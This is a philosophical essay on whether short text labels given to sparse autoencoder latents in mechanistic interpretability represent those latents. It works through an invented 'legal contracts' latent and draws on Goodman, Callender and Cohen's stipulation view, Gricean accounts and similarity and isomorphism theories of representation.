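# What makes a label for a neural network's internal feature a representation of it

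## What are features and labels, and what would it mean for one to represent the other?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers divide a network into smaller units, try to work out what each unit does, and often summarize the result in a short phrase, called a label, such as "Arabic script" or "legal contracts". The units themselves are long lists of numbers, so people who want to know what is in a network usually start from the labels. How a label relates to its unit is a question about representation, which philosophers were debating long before neural networks existed.

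*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of interpreting a network into three steps: decomposing the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. Labels belong to the second step, and the review treats every description as a hypothesis until someone tests it. The first step determines which parts there are to label.

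### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the network computes a list of numbers called the activation. We can treat the activation as a vector, or a point in a space with one axis for each number. A neuron is one position in the list.

Labelling every neuron is difficult because many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study by the company Anthropic of a very small language model, describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text, a mixture that no short phrase covers.

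An alternative to labeling single neurons is to label directions in a layer's activation space. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and its activation on some token is (3, 4). The direction (0.6, 0.8) assigns a fixed weight to each neuron, and the activation extends 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 units along it. A single neuron corresponds to the direction (1, 0) or (0, 1). A layer with 512 neurons has 512 of these single-neuron directions and infinitely many others. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, which works as long as only a few of the properties are present at a time. If that is right, labels should be attached to directions, and researchers must find out which ones.

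### Sparse autoencoders and their loss

The usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small auxiliary network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first one. Its encoder, its decoder and the loss that its training minimises fit in one formula:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1\Big],\qquad z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

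Here x is an activation, a list of n numbers. The encoder turns x into a longer list z with m entries, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then computes x̂, an approximation of x, from z. Training adjusts the numbers in the matrices W and the vectors b. The loss has two terms, averaged over many activations. The first is the squared distance between x and x̂, which is small when the approximation is close. The second is the sum of the entries of z, multiplied by a constant λ, and it is small when most of the entries are zero.

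Each entry of z is a latent. Latent i has a row in the encoder matrix, which determines when it is active and how strongly, and a column in the decoder matrix, which is the direction it contributes to the rebuilt activation. Bricken and colleagues fixed these columns at length one. Without some such restriction, training could make the penalty ineffective by shrinking the entries of z and lengthening the columns to compensate. They trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and studied one with 4,096 in detail.

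Neither term of the loss measures whether a person can understand a latent. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) points out that the objective considers only one layer's activations, not the computations that produced them or will use them. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish the reconstruction and sparsity that the objective rewards from the recovery of any particular structure in the model. Researchers include the sparsity penalty in the hope that sparse decompositions will also be readable. But Sharkey and colleagues note that a dictionary that is large and sparse enough ends up with one latent for each data point, which hardly helps a reader.

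Bricken and colleagues looked for a numerical measure of interpretability but did not find a satisfactory one. They first tried measuring the total information in the autoencoder and the data, but this did not generally correlate with how interpretable the latents seemed. They ended up relying on a combination of how often the latents fired, the reconstruction error, toy models with known answers, and their own inspection of the latents.

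### Where the label comes in

So somebody has to add the labels after training. The simplest way is to collect the passages of text on which a latent is most active and look for what they have in common. A person or a language model can do this.

This report uses an invented example from here on. Suppose researchers train an SAE with 16,384 latents on a middle layer of a language model. Latent 4,711 is zero on nearly all text. The passages that activate it most strongly come from apartment leases, software licences and an employment agreement, and it reaches 7.2 on the word "indemnify" in one of the leases. Someone reads twenty of these passages and labels the latent "legal contracts".

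The latent already had a tag before that, the number 4,711. Given the dictionary, this number identifies one row of the encoder and one column of the decoder, but it carries no information about either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that the order of the dictionary's columns is arbitrary, and the formula above shows why. If we shuffle the columns of the decoder, and shuffle the rows of the encoder and its bias in the same way, the entries of z change places, but x̂ and the sum of the entries stay the same, so the loss is the same too. The latent is number 4,711 and not number 12 only because of how training happened to begin.

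The phrase is a worse tag than the number because it can fit several latents. Bricken and colleagues identify each latent with a string such as A/1/3450, which stands for model A, training run 1, entry 3,450. They call this latent an Arabic script feature, but several others in the same dictionary also fire on Arabic script. One of them, A/1/3399, is active on the first piece of a character that the model's vocabulary splits in two, while A/1/3450 is active only on the last piece.

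The phrase "Arabic script" gives a reader some idea of which texts will activate a latent, which an identifier like A/1/3450 does not. When the same team trained a second model from a different random starting point, the latent that best matched A/1/3450 was B/1/1334, with a correlation of 0.91 between their activations. The phrase applies to both latents, but nothing in the two identifiers suggests a connection. People want the phrase for this additional information, which can be wrong in a way that an assigned number cannot.

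### Vehicle and content

A latent may itself represent something outside the model, which is a separate matter from what its label represents. Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that does the representing, from its content, what that state represents. In a brain, the vehicle might be the firing rate of some neurons and the content the presence of a predator. In the example, the vehicle would be the latent (or the direction in the model that it tracks) and the content would be legal contracts, or whatever else the latent turns out to be about.

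The word "feature" can refer to either side of this distinction. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that researchers use it sometimes for a component of the model and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* finds both uses within single papers. For example, one well-known article on image models describes features in the network that are "connected by weights", but also neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of the dog.

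Definitions of "feature" have not converged since. Even for the vehicle alone, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses of the word: neurons, linear directions, entries in an SAE's dictionary, and components of circuits. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses "feature" for the content, a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes, and "feature vector" for the direction that encodes it. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reserves "feature" for a concept the model really operates on and uses "latent" for a learned direction that may or may not encode one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) combines vehicle and content, defining a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activity predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it.

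The definition of "feature" affects what a label can get wrong. If a feature is a pattern in the input, then the legal-contracts feature is about legal contracts by definition, and the only open question is which part of the network encodes it. But if a feature is a unit in the network, calling it the legal-contracts feature makes a claim about that unit, which may be false. *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are good for, defines an "interpretable feature" as one whose values match the presence or absence of a single concept. On that definition, a latent (an entry in an SAE's dictionary) is an interpretable feature only if a label naming such a concept is true of it. Here, "feature" will mean a candidate unit inside the model, and whether a given latent is also a feature of the model remains an open question.

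### Three relations

With the vehicle and the content apart, the example contains three relations that the phrase "legal contracts" tends to run together:

1. Latent 4,711 represents something in the world, perhaps legal contracts.
2. The label "legal contracts" stands for latent 4,711.
3. By means of the label, somebody says of latent 4,711 that it responds to legal contracts, or that it means legal contracts.

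A library catalogue has the same structure. A book can be about whales even if no one has catalogued it. Its catalogue card has a shelf mark, which readers use to find the book, and a subject heading, which describes what the book is about. The heading can be wrong even when the shelf mark is right.

Each relation can hold when another fails. If latent 4,711 represents contracts, it did so before anyone wrote a label. The label might stand for the latent even if the latent represents nothing, for instance because it is a by-product of the SAE's training, as some critics suspect of many latents. Or suppose the latent is just as active on chess regulations and monastic rules, so that it tracks numbered provisions of any kind. Then it does not respond to contracts in particular, but a researcher who tells a colleague to look at the legal-contracts latent will still direct the colleague to number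 4,711.

Standing for a latent is different from saying something about it. Callender and Cohen draw a similar distinction in *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation* (2006), between representing things and representing facts. In their example, a person's left hand can represent the family cat, and it can also represent that the cat is on the mat. The label "legal contracts" doesn't fit either case neatly. In ordinary English it refers to contracts, not to a row and a column of numbers, so some further step must attach it to the latent. It also isn't a sentence, so a reader who takes it as a description has to supply the missing words, and the description will differ depending on whether they choose "responds to" or "means".

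How much "means" differs from "responds to" depends on what it takes for an internal state to represent something. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the conceptions of representation used in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into three levels. On the most permissive, a state represents whatever it carries information about. Latent 4,711 would then represent contracts if its value depended statistically on whether the text was a contract, and "means" would add little to "responds to". A more demanding conception requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format that later processing could use. The most demanding requires that the system actually use the state, so that the state affects what happens downstream.

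Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels by correctness, since different research projects need different ones. But the permissive conception creates a problem for anyone who writes labels. Baker and colleagues give the example of a cell in the visual cortex that responds where a bright patch meets a dark one. If carrying information is enough for representation, the cell represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, all at once. Latent 4,711 would likewise represent contracts, formal English and documents that lawyers draft, if it correlates with each. Correlation alone therefore can't justify a label that singles out one of these contents.

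### The question in two forms

Asking whether "legal contracts" represents latent 4,711 therefore involves two questions, which Callender and Cohen distinguish for scientific models. The constitution question is what makes a model a representation of its target, and the normative question is what makes that representation correct. They think many authors confuse the two, although the normative question presupposes an answer to the constitution question and has no deeper connection with it. For the label, the constitution question is what makes the phrase a representation of the latent at all, rather than just two words stored next to a number in a database. The normative question is what the latent must be like for the phrase to be correct. Researchers who score labels by how well they predict a latent's activity are working on this second question.

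The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) also lists standards of accuracy as a separate problem. It adds that any theory must treat an inaccurate representation as a misrepresentation rather than a failure to represent. In the example, "legal contracts" could therefore be wrong about a latent that tracks numbered provisions and still represent it.

The condition leaves open what makes the phrase a representation of the latent. Callender and Cohen hold that it is enough for somebody to stipulate that it is one. According to the encyclopedia, scientific representations must also let people reason from the representation to conclusions about the target, which lexicographical and indexical representations do not. The bare number 4,711 seems to belong with those, since nobody can learn anything about the latent by thinking about the number. A reader can infer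 from "legal contracts", for example, that the latent will be active on a lease and inactive on a soup recipe. The accounts disagree on whether this makes the phrase a representation in a sense that the number is not, or only a more useful tag.

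## Can a label represent a feature just because someone says it does?

If stipulation is enough for representation, then "legal contracts" represents latent 4,711 as soon as somebody decides that it does. "Soup recipes" or the bare number would do just as well. This view draws on Nelson Goodman's *Languages of Art* (1968), which is a general theory of symbols, and Callender and Cohen's paper on scientific models. Neither work deals with neural networks, so applying their arguments to latent 4,711 extends them to a new case.

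### Goodman's case against resemblance

Goodman argued that for a picture, representing a thing cannot be the same as resembling it, because the two relations have different logical properties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Resemblance is symmetric, so if a portrait resembles the Duke of Wellington, the Duke also resembles the portrait. It is also reflexive, since everything resembles itself. Representation generally has neither property. The Duke does not represent his portrait or himself.

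With latents we can put a number on the resemblance, such as the correlation of 0.91 between the two Arabic script latents, A/1/3450 and B/1/1334. For any two latents a and b that are sometimes active, the correlation ρ satisfies

$$\rho(a,b)=\rho(b,a),\qquad \rho(a,a)=1$$

The high correlation between these two latents supports only the conclusion that they are active on much the same text. If it made one latent represent the other, the two would represent each other, and each would represent itself even better, because it correlates perfectly with itself.

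A defender of resemblance could deny that it is symmetric. The psychologist Amos Tversky, for example, developed an account on which A can be more similar to B than B is to A. But the encyclopedia points out that this does not solve the problem with reflexivity. Any two things also resemble each other in some respect. The phrase "legal contracts" and the numbers that define latent 4,711 may be stored on the same hard drive, but that similarity does not make the phrase represent the latent.

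Goodman based representation on denotation, the relation between a label and what it labels, rather than on resemblance. He called denotation "the core of representation", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) reports, and he treated pictures as labels for their subjects, like names and predicates. Cameron (1985), in *Nelson Goodman's 'Theory of Symbols'*, objects that Goodman assumed this without argument, and adds that Goodman himself was struck by the omission ten years later. Refuting the resemblance theory does not establish the denotation theory, because a picture might, for instance, direct our attention to an object by causing us to see it, without denoting it.

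Cameron's objection matters more for pictures than for labels. No one expects the words "legal contracts" to look like the row and column of numbers they label. Words are the clearest case of denotation, and Goodman modelled his account of pictures on them.

Goodman did not explain how a word or a picture comes to denote one thing rather than another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was interested in the "routes" of reference (the different ways in which symbols can refer) and not in its "roots" (how particular marks came to be correlated with particular things). When he did discuss the roots, he appealed to habit. Some labels become "entrenched" in a community because people keep using them, and he left historians and anthropologists to explain that. So Goodman supports the claim that a label needn't resemble its target, and that almost anything could stand for almost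 anything else, but he did not argue that one person's decision is enough to make it do so.

### A false predicate does not denote

Goodman's theory also makes it hard to say that a wrong label represents its latent. He counted both names and predicates as labels that denote. "John F. Kennedy" denotes one man, while "blue" denotes each blue thing separately. As a nominalist, he did not believe in properties such as blueness beyond blue things and the words we apply to them, so for him, being blue is just being denoted by "blue" or an equivalent label. A predicate therefore denotes exactly the things it is true of, and Goodman accordingly described falsity as misassigning a label.

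The phrase "legal contracts" denotes contracts, not latents, so we have to expand it into a predicate that could apply to latents, such as "responds to legal contracts in particular". If latent 4,711 responds to numbered provisions of any kind, this predicate is false of it and does not denote it. The predicate might denote another latent in the dictionary, or nothing. So if representation is denotation and the label is a predicate, the incorrect label fails to represent latent 4,711 at all, rather than misrepresenting it.

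This result conflicts with the requirement that an inaccurate representation should still count as a representation. We can avoid the conflict because the same words can also serve as a name. The name Mill Lane denotes a street whether or not there is still a mill on it. Similarly, if researchers use "legal contracts" as a name for latent 4,711, it denotes that latent whatever the latent responds to. The phrase may therefore denote the latent as a name but not as a predicate. Someone who says that denotation is enough for representation has to specify which kind they mean, because only a name still denotes the latent when the phrase describes it inaccurately.

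Goodman also distinguished what a picture denotes from what kind of picture it is. A picture of a unicorn denotes nothing, since there are no unicorns, but it is still a unicorn-picture. The lecture notes *Theories of Pictorial Representation* give a parallel example in words, "the present King of France", which is a man-description although it describes no man. In an essay in *Critical Inquiry*, Goodman similarly said of labels in general that one that denotes nothing still marks off labels of a certain kind. By the same reasoning, "the latent that responds only to legal contracts" is a contracts-latent-description even if no latent in the dictionary fits it.

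Goodman used the two questions together to explain representation-as, where a symbol denotes one thing but belongs to a kind that suggests another. For example, a picture of the adult Wellington can be an infant-picture. A label could likewise denote latent 4,711 while portraying it as a contracts latent. But the descriptive words would not be true of latent 4,711, so something else must attach the label to it. Callender and Cohen propose what that is.

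### From thoughts to salt shakers

Callender and Cohen start from a view they call General Griceanism, after the philosopher of language Paul Grice. On this view, a small core of representations is fundamental, usually thoughts and other mental states, and everything else that represents (words, maps, equations) gets its status from that core. A theory of representation then has two stages. The first explains how the derivative representations depend on the fundamental ones, and the second explains how the fundamental ones represent anything.

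Grice's own version shows roughly how the first stage might go. He distinguished natural representations from non-natural ones. The rings of a tree represent its age, and smoke represents fire, regardless of what anybody thinks. Words and prearranged signals represent something because people produce them to communicate. Roughly, a speaker means that p by an utterance if the speaker produces it intending, in a certain way, to get some hearer to believe that p. Callender and Cohen offer this as an illustration and do not commit themselves to its details, which are controversial.

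Latent 4,711 and its label seem to fall on different sides of Grice's distinction. If the latent's activation rises when the text is a contract, it is more like a tree's rings, which indicate the tree's age. People built the network and chose its training text, but nobody decided that this latent would reach 7.2 on the word "indemnify". The label is more like a signal, because it would have no connection with latent 4,711 unless someone had made one.

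Callender and Cohen give two reasons for extending the Gricean treatment to science. First, scientists use models, sentences, pictures and thoughts to represent the same things, which would be a surprising coincidence if these kinds of representation were unrelated. Second, models seem to belong among the derivative kinds, because the border between science and non-science is so hard to draw. It would be odd if how Freud's model of the unconscious represents, or whether it represents at all, depended on whether his theory is scientific. The second point hardly needs an argument for labels, since a phrase in a database is derivative if any representation is.

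Stipulation links derivative representations to fundamental ones. In Callender and Cohen's best-known example, a salt shaker on a dinner table can represent Madagascar if you stipulate that it does. If your dinner partner then asks for your favourite land mass, you can point to the salt shaker and reasonably intend them to conclude that your favourite is Madagascar. The salt shaker does not need to resemble the island, because your thoughts can already represent Madagascar, and the stipulation extends that representation to the salt shaker.

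On this account, a researcher can make "legal contracts" represent latent 4,711 just by deciding that it does. But Callender and Cohen admit that the first stage of their account only moves the problem from objects such as salt shakers to thoughts, and that philosophers disagree sharply about how thoughts represent. The researcher has to be able to think about latent 4,711 before naming it. Nobody has seen a latent directly, so the researcher thinks of it as entry 4,711 in this dictionary, or as whatever produced the twenty passages on the screen. The decision therefore connects the phrase to the latent only through the number or some other means of picking the latent out.

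Some theories require more than stipulation. They hold that a representation must resemble its target, share its structure, or let users draw inferences about it. Callender and Cohen reply that any two things resemble each other in some way, share some structure, and allow some inference from one to the other, so in their loose form these conditions rule nothing out. Stricter versions exclude things that scientists plainly use as representations. This is a reason to doubt that anyone has found the right extra condition, but it doesn't show that there is none, and it isn't an objection to the view that different kinds of representation need different conditions.

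### What the lanterns add

The salt shaker represents a thing, but in Callender and Cohen's other main example, from Longfellow's poem about the American Revolution, lanterns represent a fact. Before the British army moves, Paul Revere and Joseph Warren agree on a code: one lantern in the church belfry if the British come by land, two if they come by sea. When Warren later hangs two lanterns, he can expect Revere to believe that the British are coming by sea. Callender and Cohen explain both cases the same way. Someone has a thought about a thing or a fact, and a stipulation gives the salt shaker or the lanterns the content of that thought.

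"Legal contracts" could work either way. Researchers could stipulate that the phrase stands for latent 4,711, as the salt shaker stands for Madagascar. Or they could adopt a rule for the whole database:

> A phrase F stored beside the number i represents that latent i responds to F.

Given this rule, storing "legal contracts" beside 4,711 is like hanging a lantern. The stipulation determines what the entry represents, but not whether the latent responds to contracts, which depends on the network, just as the lantern code did not determine the British army's route. Callender and Cohen consider a case in which the British came by sea but Warren hung one lantern. Revere would have formed a false belief, and the signal would have served its purpose badly, but it would still have been a representation. Similarly, if the latent tracks numbered provisions, the entry would misrepresent it as responding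 to contracts.

This gives Callender and Cohen an answer to the difficulty about Goodman's predicates. The number 4,711 already identifies the latent, so the phrase does not have to be true of the latent to be about it. The rule assigns the phrase its role in a claim about the latent.

The analogy is limited because "legal contracts" already has a meaning in English, whereas Warren and Revere could give two lanterns any meaning they liked. Under the rule above, the researchers decide that a stored phrase describes what the latent responds to, but not what counts as a legal contract. When a label works as a description, most of its content therefore comes from a language that the labeller did not invent.

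### Why Callender and Cohen still care about accuracy

Callender and Cohen say that any label could represent a feature, but that some labels are better than others. If you hold up your right hand with the palm towards you, its outline roughly matches Michigan's, so people can use it to show where towns lie in relation to each other. The left hand could represent Michigan too, but it would be a foolish choice when the right one is available. Callender and Cohen call such advantages pragmatic, meaning that they concern how well a representation serves its users, not whether it is one.

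Callender and Cohen call these constraints pragmatic, but they add in a footnote that they don't deny the constraints have epistemic force. Scientists want knowledge, so the practical demands on their representations will mostly be for things that help them gain it. Callender and Cohen also respond to realists, who worry that a stipulation about electrons looks no different from one about phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning bodies release. They reply that both are models, but the model of electrons is better by the standards realists care about, such as predictive and explanatory success.

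If a laboratory named its latents after racehorses, then on Callender and Cohen's view "Seabiscuit" would represent latent 4,711 as fully as "legal contracts" does. But the name would be nearly useless to someone who wanted to know which latents might be active when a model drafts a lease. A false description could be worse, because that person might act on it. Callender and Cohen can therefore agree with interpretability researchers that labels should pass demanding tests. They would only insist that a label that fails such a test still represents its latent.

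Callender and Cohen suspect that philosophers who resist their view that stipulation is enough are confusing what makes something a representation with what makes it a good one. Daniela Bailer-Jones, for example, worried that if people could simply stipulate what represents what, a model might not be about the world in any informative way. Callender and Cohen may be right about some critics. But their suggestion only explains why people might wrongly believe that stipulation isn't enough, and we would still need a reason to think that it is.

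### Can Humpty Dumpty label a latent?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this position Stipulative Fiat and defines it as the view that a model represents a target if and only if a user of the model stipulates that it does. One objection is that this doesn't explain how anybody learns about the target by reasoning about the model. Another is that stipulation may not establish even a bare connection between the two. In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty tells Alice that "glory" means "a nice knock-down argument", because a word means whatever he chooses it to mean. Alice doubts that he can do this, and most readers agree with her.

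The philosopher Alfred MacKay raised the problem in 1968 against Keith Donnellan, whose theory of reference gave a large role to the speaker's intentions. MacKay argued that if intentions determine what we refer to, then anyone could refer to anything with any words. Donnellan replied the same year that people cannot intend to convey a meaning unless they have some expectation that their audience will recognise it. Humpty Dumpty has given Alice no reason to expect "glory" to mean "a nice knock-down argument", but someone who had just told that story could use the word that way and be understood.

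A researcher might store "soup recipes" beside latent 4,711 and privately mean that the latent responds to legal contracts. If Donnellan is right, the researcher cannot seriously intend to tell her colleagues this, because she knows they will read the phrase as English. Callender and Cohen partly agree. They call the diner's intention reasonable and say the salt shaker works better if the other person knows about the stipulation. But they treat a secret stipulation as only a practical failure, because the salt shaker would still represent Madagascar even though nobody else would know.

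I think stipulation is enough for a name but not for a description, and the examples that make it look sufficient are mostly names. A researcher can use "soup recipes" as her private name for latent 4,711, and it will work in her notebook as well as any other name. But if the phrase is a description in a shared database, her private decision doesn't seem to determine what it represents. Under the rule they all follow, her colleagues will correctly take the entry to mean that the latent responds to soup recipes, and that claim will be false. She can claim at most that she meant something else by it.

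We can keep most of Callender and Cohen's view without accepting that anyone can make one thing represent another just by saying so. Adam Toon pointed out in 2010 that General Griceanism requires only some explanation of how derivative representations depend on fundamental ones. That explanation need not be a bare act of stipulation. Callender and Cohen's reasons for extending Grice's approach to science support the claim that models depend on minds in some way, but not the much stronger claim that one person's decision is enough. The examples differ on this point, since one diner can decide alone what the salt shaker represents, whereas Warren and Revere had to agree on their code.

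Quentin Ruyant went further in this direction in 2021 with what he calls "true Griceanism". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he still reduces scientific representation to something more basic, but the reduction is not trivial. It involves complex sequences of mental states and purposeful behaviour, and takes into account the communal practices in which people use a model.

Ruyant's proposal seems to suit labels better than the salt shaker does. Researchers search a dictionary for a phrase, look up the number beside it, switch that latent on or off, and report the result to others who use the same dictionary. If one of them decided on a whim that "legal contracts" stood for latent 12, the others would keep using it for latent 4,711, and it would still stand for that latent in their work. A communal account can explain this, as well as why the researcher with the soup recipes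 can't make a label represent a latent just by saying so. It has more trouble with a published dictionary that hardly anyone uses, because there is not yet much of a practice for the labels to belong to.

### Who stipulates a label that a program wrote?

A diner intends the salt shaker to represent something, and Warren intends the lanterns to. Suppose instead that a program goes through a dictionary of a million latents, shows a language model some passages on which each latent is active, and stores the label the model gives beside the latent's number. Nobody has read the labels. If a label represents its latent because of somebody's intention, the candidates for that somebody are the program, its designer, and the eventual readers.

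The program is the least straightforward candidate because Callender and Cohen derive representation from mental states, and it is controversial whether language models have any. If they have none, their labels might be like the trail in Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, in which an ant crawling across sand happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill. Putnam denied that the ant had made a picture of Churchill, because it had never seen him, did not intend to depict him, and had no causal connection with him.

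The case for representation is somewhat stronger for the language model than for the ant. The passages about leases were in the model's input because latent 4,711 was active on them, so the latent helped cause the words "legal contracts". But causation isn't enough to make those words a description, since fire causes smoke and smoke does not describe fire. If causation were the only connection, the phrase would be a symptom of the latent's activity, and it would be hard to say what made it a mistaken description when the latent turned out to track numbered provisions.

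Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that there is good reason to think they can. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on its history and on the community that uses it, not only on what is in the speaker's head. For example, a person who knows almost nothing about a historical figure can still refer to him with a name picked up from other people. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and Mandelkern and Linzen think this text has the right kind of history for the models' words to refer too.

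If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, "legal contracts" in a language model's output can refer to legal contracts. That would help Callender and Cohen, who allow that the chain of derivation could start from language if mental representation turned out to be unreal. But it would not by itself connect the phrase to latent 4,711. English speakers have used "contract" for contracts for centuries, and the model can inherit that use, but there was no earlier practice of using the phrase for an entry in a newly trained dictionary. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument could therefore explain where the label's descriptive content comes from, while something else must determine which latent it describes.

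The program's designer is a better candidate for making that stipulation. Before running the program, she can stipulate that whatever phrase it returns for latent i is to describe latent i, for every i from one to a million, without knowing what any of the phrases will be. Revere and Warren also settled their code before they knew which signal would be sent. Similarly, the maker of a thermometer decides what the marks on the scale stand for but never sees most of the readings.

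This solution departs from Grice's own account in one respect. The designer has no beliefs about latent 4,711 in particular, so she does not intend anyone to believe that it responds to contracts. She intends only that, in general, readers believe what each label leads them to expect of its latent, or at least treat it as a hypothesis. That seems to be enough for the labels to have content, just as an automatic weather station can report a temperature that no forecaster had in mind, although nobody has vouched for the individual labels.

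Whether a label is correct can depend on exactly what she stipulates. Suppose a bug shifts every answer down by one row, so the program produces "soup recipes" from the passages for latent 4,710 but stores it beside latent 4,711. If the rule is that a phrase describes the latent whose number is beside it, the entry misdescribes latent 4,711. If the rule is that a phrase describes the latent whose passages prompted it, "soup recipes" may be a good description of latent 4,710 stored in the wrong place. An engineer who found the bug would probably move the million labels back rather than discard them as errors, and so would be relying on the second rule. Everyone who consulted the database before the repair, however, had been relying on the first.

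The remaining possibility is that readers make a label represent a feature. Callender and Cohen say that scientific representations depend on the mental states of their makers or users, which would allow a reader to make a phrase represent latent 4,711 by taking it to be about that latent. But if only readers' intentions counted, most of the million labels would represent nothing until someone read them. The same label could also represent different things to different people, since one reader might take "legal contracts" to be what the latent responds to and another might take it to be what the latent means. The designer can prevent this by saying which of the two the phrases are supposed to convey. If she says only that each phrase belongs to the latent with its number, readers will know which latent a phrase is about but will have to guess whether it describes what the latent responds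 to or what it means.

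## Must a label support sound inferences, or be accurate, before it represents anything?

Someone can stipulate that a salt shaker represents Madagascar, but nobody will learn about the island by examining the shaker. Critics of stipulation treat this as its main failing, because scientists build models largely to find things out. A doctor, for example, draws conclusions about a patient's bones from an X-ray. In 1991 Chris Swoyer used the term "surrogative reasoning" for this practice of reasoning about a representation to reach conclusions about its target.

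Suppose diners let a salt shaker stand for Madagascar and a pepper mill for Mozambique, with right and left on the table standing for east and west. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a salt shaker to the right of the pepper mill might then let them infer that Madagascar is east of Mozambique. But this inference depends on where the objects are and on a rule for reading their positions, neither of which is part of the stipulation that the salt shaker stands for Madagascar.

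The phrase "legal contracts", by contrast, lets a reader predict which texts will activate latent 4,711. Philosophers who think representation takes more than stipulation disagree about what else it requires. Some require that a representation allow such predictions, some that people have good reasons for making them, and some that the representation match its target.

### Similarity and shared structure

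The simplest matching requirement is that a model represents its target if and only if the two are similar. This explains surrogative reasoning, because we can learn about the target by examining the properties the model shares with it. But Goodman showed that similarity has the wrong logical properties for representation. It is also too weak a condition, since almost any two things are similar in some way.

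A label can resemble a latent only in how the two sort passages of text, since words don't look like latents. The label "soup recipes" separates soup recipes from all other passages, and latent 4,711 separates the passages that activate it from those that don't. Suppose a sample of 1,000 passages contains only one soup recipe, which doesn't activate the latent, and the only passage that does is from a lease. The two classifications agree on the other 998 passages, so they are 99.8 per cent alike, even though the label is plainly wrong.

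A defender of similarity can reply that only relevant similarities count. If we consider only the passages that activate the latent, none are soup recipes, and the agreement drops to zero. This is a sensible way to compare a label with a latent, but it turns similarity into a standard of accuracy, and a label that fell below it would not represent the latent at all.

Isomorphism is a stricter relation, which concerns only structure. A structure here is a set of objects with relations between them, and two structures are isomorphic if we can pair their objects one to one so that the relations match. For a relation R on one set and a relation R′ on the other, the pairing f must satisfy

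$$R(a,b)\iff R'(f(a),f(b))\quad\text{for all } a,b$$

A single label has hardly any structure to which this condition could apply. If we treat the phrase "legal contracts" and the latent each as one object with no relations, the two are isomorphic, but so are "Seabiscuit" and the latent. Looking for structure inside the phrase doesn't help, because "legal" and "contracts" don't correspond to different parts of the latent.

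A whole set of labels is more promising than a single label. Leases and software licences are both kinds of contract. Suppose that latents 902 and 15,030 are each active only on passages where latent 4,711 is also active, and that neither is active only where the other is. If we label 4,711 "contracts", 902 "leases" and 15,030 "software licences", then one label names a kind of another exactly when its latent is active only where the other's is. Swapping "contracts" and "leases" would break this match, so the structure can expose some mistakes.

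But it would not expose all of them. The pattern still holds if we swap "leases" and "software licences", or replace all three labels with "birds", "owls" and "sparrows". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty in physics, where gravity and the electrostatic force both fall with the square of the distance. A structure that fits several targets can't determine which of them a model represents. For labels, the pattern can help us check a dictionary once something else has attached the phrases to the latents.

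### The argument from misrepresentation

If a label had to be accurate to represent a latent, no label could misrepresent one. A label that misrepresented a latent would have to be accurate, because it represents the latent, and also inaccurate, because it describes the latent wrongly. Every wrong entry in the database would therefore fail to be about its latent.

Mauricio Suárez (2003), in *Scientific representation: against similarity and isomorphism*, argued against reducing representation to similarity or isomorphism, partly because models can misrepresent their targets. A misleading model still represents its target, even though it lacks the similarities that a requirement of relevant similarity would make essential. A model that gets its target's structure wrong also represents it without being isomorphic to it, so isomorphism can't be required even of models that have some structure.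 Misrepresentation doesn't rule out requiring similarity in any respect whatever, but only because anything would meet that condition.

One response is to lower the standard a label must meet to be a representation. If latent 4,711 tracks numbered provisions of any kind, "legal contracts" is partly right about it, so a lenient theory could count the phrase as a representation with some errors. "Soup recipes" would still not count as one. Small mistakes would then be misrepresentations but large ones would not, even though an engineer checking the database would most want to call the large ones wrong.

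Something other than accuracy must connect "soup recipes" with latent 4,711, even if a defender of accuracy calls the phrase a failed attempt to represent that latent. Otherwise, nothing would make it a failed attempt at 4,711 rather than at latent 12. The constitution question is about that connection, so the argument seems decisive against requiring each label to be accurate. Accuracy could still matter to representation, because a community might need to get some labels right before its members could treat any of them as descriptions.

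Similarity theorists can avoid the problem by bringing in the people who use the model. Giere (2004), in *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality*, proposes that the basic relation has four places, in which a scientist S uses X to represent an aspect W of the world for purposes P. James Watson, for example, used a model of tin and cardboard to represent DNA. He claimed that the two were similar in physical structure, not in material, and the angles in the model only had to be close to the real ones. Giere says explicitly that the scientist, not the similarity, does the representing, often by picking out features of the model and claiming that they resemble features of the target.

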